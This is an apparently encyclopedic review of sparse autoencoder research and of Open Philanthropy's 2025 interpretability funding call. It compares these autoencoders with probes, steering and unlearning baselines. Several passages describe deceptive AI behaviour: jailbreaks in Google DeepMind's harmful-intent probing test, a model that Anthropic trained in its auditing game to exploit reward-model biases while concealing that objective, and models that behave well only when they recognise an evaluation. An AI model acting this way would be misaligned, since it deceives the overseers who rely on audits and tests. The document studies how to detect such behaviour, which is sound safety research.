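Open Philanthropy published the call before Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give sparse autoencoders lower priority, so the announcement cannot have caused the call's demand for baselines. Open Philanthropy later edited the web page to extend the deadline, but the earlier version, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), has the same summaries of the starred area and of the search for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues' negative results on probing, which appeared on 23 February, also came too late to influence the call. The grantmakers consulted technical advisers, so they may have heard about unfinished research in private, but there is no public evidence that they did.

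Two other studies were available before the call. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reported in November that steering with latents harmed a model's overall performance. In January, *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, showed sparse autoencoders doing badly against simple methods. The grantmakers cited neither study in their discussion of steering. They based their stated case on the broader observation that researchers had found few instances where interpretability methods outperform black-box ones.

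Another likely influence is Jake Mendel, who joined Open Philanthropy in November 2024 from Apollo Research. He had been an interpretability research scientist there, according to his Open Philanthropy staff page. Apollo compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which discusses the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders at length. The guide cites Mendel's work on the geometry of features and a toy model by him and Lucius Bushnaq. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well.

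Mendel's arrival probably explains why the interpretability part is so specific. In 2023 and for most of 2024, Open Philanthropy had very few people making technical grants, and writing a list of faults like this one requires somebody who follows the research closely. It is less clear that he changed the funder's opinion, since Open Philanthropy may have hired him partly because it already wanted a more critical assessment of the field. Open Philanthropy has not said who wrote which part of the call.

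Mendel, Nadeau and Favaloro asked for demanding tests in several fields, so requiring baselines for white-box techniques doesn't show that they were unusually suspicious of interpretability. Researchers who wanted to test safeguards against a dishonest AI, for example, had to include a strong opposing team that would try to defeat the safeguards.

They were also worried about time. They thought AI systems might automate most knowledge work within a few years, which made techniques that could soon be put to use more valuable. The most plausible explanation combines these causes. A funder that had begun to feel short of time acquired the expertise to judge interpretability in detail, just as the first serious comparisons were producing mixed results. (This is an inference from the dates and the text. Open Philanthropy has not explained how it chose the criteria.)

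### Comparison with the 2021 call

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fully reverse engineer a modern network, so that people can find problems nobody anticipated | Use partial understanding on practical tasks, and find better ways to identify what models represent |
| Test of success | A rigorous account of how a network's parameters carry out an algorithm | Comparison with the strongest white-box and black-box methods, or work on a named limitation of dictionary learning |
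| View of scaling | The method must have a plausible path to complete understanding, given enough human effort | No such condition for interpretability projects, though some safety techniques must eventually work on superhuman AI |
| Attitude to the leading method | Extend the study of neurons and circuits | Treat sparse autoencoders as a breakthrough, but look for alternatives |

The table probably exaggerates how much the funder's opinion changed. Olah was describing his own research programme in 2021, whereas in 2025 Open Philanthropy's staff were choosing between many programmes.

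In 2023, Bricken and colleagues were pleased that much of mechanistic interpretability might become an engineering problem. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that the remaining obstacles to safety techniques for superhuman AI were unlikely to be a straightforward engineering challenge, and that fundamental research seemed necessary. It was writing about safety techniques in general, but the remark suggests that it did not expect larger dictionaries to be enough.

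The most important change for sparse autoencoders was in how success was judged. Olah's criteria had favoured sparse autoencoders over linear probes. In 2025, probes had their own research area, and anyone planning to use a sparse autoencoder for a practical task had to show how it compared with probes.

This is a fairer test of whether a method is useful now, but it covers less of what first made interpretability attractive. Researchers can run a comparison only after choosing a task and a way to measure success, so they already know what they are looking for. Olah's main argument was about problems nobody had thought of. One way to test for those is for one team to plant a hidden fault in a model and another to look for it. The guide includes something similar in its area on backdoors, where researchers train models to misbehave on certain inputs and others try to catch them, but it does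 not require interpretability projects to succeed at this.

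## Tests of sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Researchers were already comparing sparse autoencoders with strong baselines when Open Philanthropy asked for such comparisons in February 2025. *AxBench* had appeared in January, and two more sets of results came out by the end of March. Simpler methods outperformed sparse autoencoders in most of the comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had trained the *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, then deprioritized sparse autoencoder research.

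### Probing in difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues chose probing as their test because they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage there. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples when they are few or unreliable. A probe that uses only a handful of latents is less likely to do this if the latents represent real concepts.

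The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one sentence follows logically from another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text and took the layer 20 activation at the last token. For the sparse autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. The baselines were logistic regression on the whole activation (the usual linear probe) and four other standard classifiers. They repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

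Each probe's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

Anyone who tries many probes will find some that beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a procedure they called the "quiver of arrows", which compares two imaginary researchers. The first uses validation data, which are examples held back from training, to choose the best baseline for each dataset, then tests it on separate data. The second does the same but can also choose a sparse autoencoder probe. Sparse autoencoder probes are useful only if the second researcher gets better test results.

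With plenty of balanced data, the second researcher chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected no benefit here, so they made the conditions harder. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of "yes" examples from 5 to 95 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. The latents brought no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings. (Wrong labels also spoil the validation data, so for that condition they compared one sparse autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.)

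In the last condition, the test text differed in kind from the training text. On eight such datasets, the sparse autoencoder probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A single latent did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, had worked in several languages, so a latent's meaning in English is a poor guide to how widely it applies.

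Irrelevant latents were a smaller part of the problem. The researchers had a language model rank eight latents by relevance to the task, then kept only the top one. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another, much less than it had fallen when the text changed.

### Why early positive results disappeared

Earlier, in October 2024, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic had reported that sparse autoencoder probes were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. They took the highest value that each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, so their classifier could use evidence from every token. For the baseline, they did the same with each number in the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues considered this baseline weak because a single number in an activation is unlikely to mean anything by itself, and it worked poorly when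 they tried it.

They built a better baseline that can also read the whole prompt. It learns two directions, q and v. For each token's activation xₜ, the product xₜ · q determines how much weight wₜ the token gets, and the weights add up to 1. The product xₜ · v measures how strongly the token indicates the concept. The score for the prompt is then

score = w₁(x₁ · v) + w₂(x₂ · v) + w₃(x₃ · v) + …

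Sparse autoencoder probes beat the baseline on 2.2 percent of the datasets when both used only the last token. When the sparse autoencoder probes could use every token, they won on 19.6 percent in a trial on 60 datasets. This fell to 8.7 percent against a new baseline that could also use every token. Most of the apparent advantage had therefore come from giving only the sparse autoencoder probes access to the whole prompt.

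Something similar happened when the researchers used latents to find faults in datasets. One latent seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the disputed sentences were ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models suggested that a quarter of the labels were wrong, although the models may have made mistakes too. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation helped separate human writing from ChatGPT's, because the human samples were more likely to end in a space and ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop.

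Kantamneni and colleagues later found that they could have used logistic regression to notice both faults, by reading the sentences whose labels differed from its predictions or the tokens that activated it most. The sparse autoencoder still had some advantages. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than the linear probe. Latents can also reveal several independent patterns in a dataset, while a probe gives only the one direction that best fits the labels. Researchers can save time by looking up existing descriptions of latents on Neuronpedia, a public website.

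Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight sparse autoencoder designs, from the 2023 original to the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder of December 2024, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Later designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant.

These results are only limited evidence about sparse autoencoders in general. The researchers used the same layer for every task, although a model may represent some concepts more clearly in other layers. A linear probe can make up for a badly chosen layer by combining many weak signals, which a probe on a few latents cannot do. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledged that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Probing also cannot show how well sparse autoencoders find concepts that nobody has thought to label.

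### Detection and steering in *AxBench*

*AxBench* covers more concepts than any of the earlier steering studies and tests detection and steering on the same concepts. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, used Neuronpedia's descriptions of *Gemma Scope* latents to get 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B.

For each concept, a language model wrote examples of text that did or did not express it. The supervised methods used 144 training examples. The detection test included difficult negative examples, in which a word related to the concept appeared in a different sense.

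The researchers tested steering by giving the model ordinary instructions and trying to make it bring the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which heavily penalises a low rating on any of them. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3 ÷ (½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

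| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new supervised method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
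| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Sparse autoencoders did badly at both tasks, but for different reasons. In detection, most of the gap disappeared when the researchers used the labelled examples, instead of Neuronpedia's description, to choose a latent. The dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but the description had led the researchers to the wrong one. They accepted part of this criticism, writing that Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to concern particular tokens and miss abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the low scores.

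The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, scored 0.914. The researchers attributed its success to regularities in text written by language models, so the differences among the best methods are probably a poor guide to which would work on real text.

Choosing a latent with labelled examples did not improve steering. The gap between detection and steering was clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder. A direction that detects a concept may therefore not work for steering a model toward it. On the larger model, prompting scored above 1, while no method that steered along a single direction scored more than 0.63.

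The supervised methods had the advantage of labels, which the sparse autoencoders lacked, but the labels were very cheap. *AxBench* puts the cost of each generated example at less than $0.00006, so a full training set for one concept cost under a cent. Doing without labels is therefore worth very little when the concept is already known. However, someone has to identify the concept first, and in this test the list of concepts came from the sparse autoencoders. Because every method received the same list, the scores gave the sparse autoencoders no credit for finding the concepts.

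Open Philanthropy was one of the study's funders. The researchers also thanked Jake Mendel, who helped run the February 2025 call, for discussing the work's direction and framing. He probably knew what they were testing before they published, though it is unclear whether he had seen the results. This is the best public evidence that such comparisons influenced the call directly.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal. They suspected that poor descriptions had hurt the steering results too, so they instead described latents by matching them to the topic tags that users give Stack Exchange posts. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 of the site's forums and checked how often each latent was active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the others. After filtering out rare tags and latents with little apparent effect on the output,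 they kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each latent.

On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. When Jørgensen and Hansen tried 100 random latents with the descriptions from Neuronpedia, the scores were roughly as low as those in *AxBench*, which suggests that the choice of latents and descriptions accounted for most of the difference in scores.

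The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA scores came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts and layers. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the descriptions were simpler, so LoRA might have too. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen selected the latents that best matched some tag. Their results show that a dictionary contains good latents for steering, but a company that wants to control a particular behaviour needs a good latent for that behaviour.

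Jørgensen and Hansen did not recommend steering with latents for commercial products. They described it as controlled damage to the model and thought it was mainly useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent's description is correct.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

In principle, a developer could use a sparse autoencoder for unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a model, by finding the latents for a dangerous subject and suppressing them. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this with knowledge relevant to biological weapons in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. Kantamneni and colleagues report that Farrell and colleagues fixed the values of related latents and found this less effective than the baselines.

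This result may depend on how they intervened. The later paper *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) supports a different version of the technique, in which a latent is fixed at a chosen value only under certain conditions. A conditional intervention can leave the model unchanged most of the time, which was also the main attraction of the steering that Karvonen and colleagues used to prevent regular expressions. The disagreement is a reason to treat the 2024 result as evidence about one technique, not about every use of latents for unlearning.

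### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The most influential test came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders. In March 2025, the team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), a set of informal reports. Neel Nanda, who led the team, had funded research on sparse autoencoders through Manifund.

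The team reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, they should already make something new possible. It looked for a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where the method might have an advantage, and chose detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These included requests with jailbreaks, which are additions to a prompt meant to get past a model's safeguards.

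The researchers expected a sparse autoencoder to do well on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They thought harmful intent might be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each would have its own latent or small group of latents. A probe on those latents should then ignore accidental features of the training data that an ordinary probe might learn.

The test used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples. The harmful training requests came from HarmBench, a collection made for testing safeguards, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution examples came from other collections.

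The team added four jailbreaks to harmful training requests and held back two others for the out-of-distribution test. It also made harmless requests look harmful. In training, for example, some prompts quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to count its words. In the out-of-distribution test, other prompts asked the model to repeat such a request in capitals or give synonyms for its key words. A probe that had only learned to recognise alarming words would misclassify these prompts.

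The ordinary linear probe, which the team called "dense" because it uses the whole activation, was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. No single latent did as well, and most could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse out of distribution. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The gap was often small, and five latents were enough to close most of it.

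One possible reason was that the original *Gemma Scope* autoencoders had not been trained on the right kind of text. Those for the chat model were trained on its activations as it processed general text formatted as user prompts, rather than real conversations. The team trained new autoencoders entirely on chat data and also fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both helped by about the same amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe.

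The researchers then tested whether the sparse autoencoder was losing information about harmful intent. A probe on 20 latents could fail because it uses the wrong 20, even if the full dictionary contains the necessary information. They therefore trained a dense probe on the reconstruction x̂, which is built from every active latent, instead of the original activation x. If this probe does worse than a probe on x, the choice of latents cannot be the cause.

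On examples like those in training, the probe on the reconstruction was worse by only 0.002. On examples unlike those in training, it was worse by 0.048 with the original autoencoders and by 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The team concluded that the autoencoders discard information relevant to harmful intent. The drop in performance is small in absolute terms, but it occurs on unfamiliar attacks, where a safety monitor most needs to be reliable. A test that used only examples like those in training would have missed it.

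The experiment does not quite prove that the information has gone. Both probes were nearly perfect on the training data, which therefore gave no reason to prefer a direction that generalises well over one that does not. The reconstruction may still contain a good direction that the probe did not find. Training a probe on some of the unfamiliar examples would help to settle this. (This is an inference from the design, and Smith and colleagues do not discuss it.)

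The team did find one practical use for the latents, which was revealing accidental patterns in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the Alpaca requests contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar patterns before the final comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which would probably have learned the same patterns and generalised worse, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. However, the team thought it might have found the patterns in other ways.

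Smith and colleagues were unsure how to interpret the main result. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the autoencoder could be working correctly while the probe combines many other concepts. Or the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. The researchers were no longer confident that even a perfect sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe out of distribution. But they wanted to detect things like harmful intent, so the method was less useful to them whichever explanation was right.

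### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues wrote that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", but that sparse autoencoders would "remain a tool in our toolkit". They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in the method, though in a longer passage they wrote "somewhat over invested". They said they were not committing to giving up sparse autoencoders and did not think everyone else should stop working on them.

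The harmful-intent experiment alone would not have changed their plans. They also relied on the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, the unlearning results of Farrell and colleagues, and *AxBench*. Because nobody knew which tasks suited the method best, no single failure worried them much, but they were concerned that convincing successes had been so hard to find. They considered most of the existing successes, including the work on regular expressions, rather niche or contrived.

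These studies were not fully independent of one another. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote both the Google DeepMind report and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy worked on both the Google DeepMind report and the unlearning study. Several of the studies also used the same *Gemma Scope* autoencoders, so a fault in those could have affected more than one result. On the other hand, most of these researchers had helped to develop the method and had good reason to want it to succeed.

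The team still wanted some research on sparse autoencoders, but recommended less work on balancing sparsity against reconstruction error and more on understanding why the method fails at practical tasks. Open Philanthropy had said much the same a month earlier. Smith and colleagues mentioned Matryoshka sparse autoencoders as a hopeful example, which seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. They were also interested in ways to train acceptable autoencoders with less compute, since a dictionary of features can be useful without being perfect.

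Their report also includes an improvement to the method. Some latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these are often impossible to interpret. The usual penalty for JumpReLU autoencoders depends only on the average number of active latents, so it penalizes a few frequently active latents no more than many rarely active ones. The team added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. This removed most of the high-frequency latents and made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

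The team said it next planned to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering. In December 2025 it described its wider programme as "pragmatic" interpretability, which starts from a safety problem and measures progress on concrete tasks instead of aiming to reverse engineer whole networks, as the 2021 Open Philanthropy call had.

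In the same month, Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, so the company had not abandoned the method. The release is consistent with the March announcement, which had lowered the priority of research to improve sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. However, training and publishing a collection for other people to use is a large investment, which suggests that the company still expected researchers to benefit from sparse autoencoders.

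Many other researchers also continued this work. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 50 to 100 people working full time. The estimate dates from after the announcement, which the entry includes in its list of critiques.

### Whether latents reflect the model

A sparse autoencoder can perform worse than a linear probe and still describe a model correctly. Other researchers have tested the description itself by checking whether a sparse autoencoder would produce equally convincing latents if there were nothing to find.

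One way to test a sparse autoencoder is to train it on a model that has learned nothing. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues published a study that did this, using transformers (the type of network behind language models) with random weights. They first titled it *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later renamed it *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The new title is a narrower and more useful claim. If the automatic interpretability scores are about as good for a random model as for a trained one, a high score does not show that the latents reflect anything the model has learned.

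The latents themselves may still differ. In the similar check by Bricken and colleagues, many latents from the randomised model responded to only one token. Such a latent is easy to describe, so it could get a high automatic score even though it reveals very little.

Another test is to repeat the training from a different random start. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) and found that the resulting dictionaries differed. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a dictionary lists the model's true features, because two such lists ought to agree, but it matters less to someone who only wants useful latents. If a model has many more features than a dictionary can hold, two dictionaries may contain different selections of real ones.

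Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026). In the first test, they used artificial activations because the true features of real ones are unknown. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with exactly 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, and counted how many true features had a latent pointing in nearly the same direction.

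In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of the features, so the task was possible. The other three, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, recovered almost none. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, although its reconstructions accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the activations.

In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in language models. All four autoencoders explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered between 7 and 9 percent. The often-quoted figure of 9 percent is therefore the highest result among those three and does not include TopK.

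The recovered features were almost all common. Training favors these because a latent for a common feature reduces the reconstruction error on many more examples. The rarest features in the experiment occurred about once in 300,000 activations, and the autoencoders unsurprisingly missed them. This is still a problem for safety, because the concepts that worry people most, such as deliberate deception, may also be rare. The experiment also left out the correlations between features that real networks have, which Korznikov and colleagues argued would only make the task harder.

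The second test used sparse autoencoders trained on real activations, but with limits on what some parts could learn. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the encoder's weights stayed fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a third, the decoder's directions could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. If the usual measurements reflect what a sparse autoencoder has learned, a fully trained one should score much better than all three.

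The results below are for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activations. Probing accuracy is for the single best latent, where random guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

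| Version | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one whose directions stayed near their random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the dictionary's more than 70,000 latents, which are enough that some will match almost any concept by chance.

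Korznikov and colleagues overstate these results when they say that the baselines match trained autoencoders. No single baseline does well on every measure, and the baselines get close on all of them only if the best one is chosen separately for each. Across all the layers and models tested, the fully trained autoencoders had significantly better reconstructions in all 30 comparisons, better probing accuracy in 21 and better editing scores in 20. Training usually helps, but by less than one would expect if the scores measured the discovery of real features.

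The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature. A latent could therefore combine 0.8 of its random direction r with 0.6 of a feature's direction f:

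d = 0.8r + 0.6f

This satisfies the limit and has a similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, roughly 30 times what chance would typically give. (The calculation follows from the limit and is not in the paper.) When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing accuracy from 0.659 to 0.637. These declines are small, so their argument partly holds, but this baseline cannot show what a dictionary achieves without learning anything.

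Korznikov and colleagues presented their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. They suggested that anyone who proposes a new design should first show that it clearly beats versions with random parts. On real activations, the partly random versions came roughly as close to TopK as to the other designs, even though TopK had succeeded with artificial data.

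## Results in favour of sparse autoencoders and the dispute over their promise

In almost every test where sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods, researchers chose a concept in advance and measured how well each method could detect, insert or remove it. Sparse autoencoders have done better when people did not know in advance what they were looking for. Olah based his 2021 case for interpretability on that situation, because he was most concerned about problems nobody had thought to test for.

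### Anthropic's auditing game

In March 2025, the month of Google DeepMind's announcement, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an experiment in which one team deliberately trained a fault into a language model and other teams had to identify the fault.

The fault was a hidden objective. Companies often train language models with reward models, networks that score answers by how much people would probably like them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study of the same model, reports that training taught the model that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to exploit these biases and to conceal the objective from users. For example, it tended to add chocolate when a user asked for a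 banana bread recipe. An auditor could notice one such habit without guessing the reason for it.

The experiment tested whether teams with black-box or white-box access could discover the objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

This is good evidence that such tools can help in an audit, but it does not show that a sparse autoencoder was necessary. Amodei was writing about interpretability tools in general, and his wording suggests that some teams succeeded without such tools. Black-box techniques also seem to have worked well on this model, particularly prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. To find out whether the autoencoder was necessary or only convenient,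 researchers would have to give similar teams the same data and time, and let only some of them use it.

The teams also knew there was something to find. In an ordinary audit, the model may have no hidden objective, and the auditors have to decide when they have searched enough.

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

A few months later, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) offered an explanation for the mixed record in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argued that sparse autoencoders may be worse than other methods for acting on known concepts, as in probing, steering and unlearning, where the researcher supplies the concept, but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher doesn't know that it matters to the question being studied, even if they understand the concept itself. For example, a researcher may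 understand what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

Their main example is hypothesis generation, from an earlier study that Movva led. The researchers start with texts and an outcome for each, such as news headlines and the number of readers who engaged with them. They train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole texts. Then they select the latents that best predict the outcome and have a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis about what attracts readers. The latents learned from headlines included ones for protest, economic inequality and cats.

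Movva and colleagues compared this procedure with topic models, counts of short phrases, and asking a language model for hypotheses. The sparse autoencoder produced more statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them more helpful. Open Philanthropy had asked for this kind of result in February 2025: better performance than several baselines on a task that people outside interpretability care about.

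Researchers have also used this approach to study language models themselves. One group compared the outputs of two versions of the open model OLMo 2 and found that the larger was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. Movva and colleagues studied data that developers use to train models, looking for features that predict which of two answers people prefer. They found that people often preferred toxic answers and often rejected answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. A developer might want to know this before training on the data, but might not think to check for it.

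Peng and colleagues gave two reasons for the failures on known concepts. A probe on latents has less information than a probe on the original activation, because the reconstruction is imperfect. Prompting steers language models well because developers train them to follow instructions. For discovery, by contrast, a dictionary reduces an unmanageable number of possible concepts to a searchable list. Researchers can also check what they find without relying on the latent. For example, if a latent leads them to think that protest may matter, they can have a language model label every headline for protest directly. An unreliable latent therefore does much less harm in discovery than in detection.

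### How well the distinction fits the evidence

The distinction fits the auditing game, where the task was to find the objective. It also fits the probing datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues, where labels defined the concept from the start, and *AxBench*, which did not score whether methods could discover concepts.

Kantamneni and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to find faults in datasets, but logistic regression could have revealed the same faults. Simple methods can therefore also discover things, at least when there are labels to start from.

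Hypothesis generation also starts from a kind of label, the recorded number of people who engaged with each headline. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective has no record of when the model is pursuing it. The auditor can compare the model with an earlier version, as in the OLMo study, or read through the active latents and hope to notice something suspicious. Success with headlines is only indirect evidence that either approach would work.

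The information lost through imperfect reconstruction also does not fully explain why latents did not help with small or mislabelled datasets. Discarding information can be an advantage with such datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues had thought that latents might help there.

The independent check catches only false alarms, which is its most important limit for safety. If a latent suggests a wrong hypothesis, the labels will contradict it. But if the dictionary has no latent for the concept, or the latent is inactive in the cases that matter, there is no hypothesis to check. This limit is an inference from the procedure. Missing a few ideas matters little in a study of headlines, but an auditor might miss the one fault that makes a model dangerous. Such gaps are likely, since even the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had no latents for many London boroughs.

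Peng and colleagues did not claim that sparse autoencoders are useless for known concepts, and they cited some newer positive results there. They also acknowledged that readers who think the most important problems involve known concepts would not be persuaded to pay more attention to the method. They drew the distinction after the main results were in, so it should be judged by whether it predicts later results.

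### Attribution graphs

Peng and colleagues count transcoders as a kind of sparse autoencoder. This lets them include one of the most impressive results in the field, Anthropic's 2025 study of the "biology" of a language model (Lindsey and colleagues).

The study used attribution graphs, which show how a model reached a particular output. Researchers first use transcoders to express the model's computation on one prompt as a set of active latents. They then estimate how much each latent contributed to later latents and to the output. The estimate treats the model as linear near that prompt, so each contribution is the latent's value multiplied by the strength of its connection. Researchers remove the weak connections to make the graph readable, and can test it by changing some latents and checking whether the output changes as expected.

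In one case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A latent for Dallas activated a latent for Texas, which combined with a latent for "capital" to produce Austin. In another case, the model added 36 and 59. One latent represented a final digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they produced 95.

The best-known case is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line. Experiments that altered the latents confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Peng and colleagues point out that this finding depended on having a precise latent. If the same latent had responded to every animal, nobody could have told whether the model was planning or improvising.

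These graphs are closer to the algorithms Olah wanted in 2021 than a dictionary of activations is, but each one covers a single prompt. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions. The results also support transcoders more directly than they support the sparse autoencoders that had failed at probing and steering.

### Audits of Claude models

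AI companies publish system cards for many of their models, describing the tests they ran before release. A model might behave well in these tests only because it recognises that it is being evaluated. Researchers with access to the model's activations can try to suppress this recognition and repeat the test.

Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet. Nanda (2025) used the work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for simpler tools, because plain activation steering had proved more effective than complex methods. Anthropic's work is a clear case of interpretability contributing to a developer's safety testing, but it gives little support to sparse autoencoders in particular.

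Gurnee and colleagues (2026) re-examine an incident from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, four cases from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, and a test of Sonnet 4.5. Their main tool is a new technique called the Jacobian lens, and they use sparse autoencoders only as a cross-check. Anthropic also published a summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

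The lens finds words that an activation disposes the model to say, either now or later. For each layer, the researchers took a thousand prompts and calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the results into a matrix J. To read an activation h, they compute

scores = W · norm(Jh)

where norm is a standard rescaling and W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are the reading. Nobody has to train a dictionary or write descriptions of latents, and nobody has to choose a concept beforehand, as a linear probe requires.

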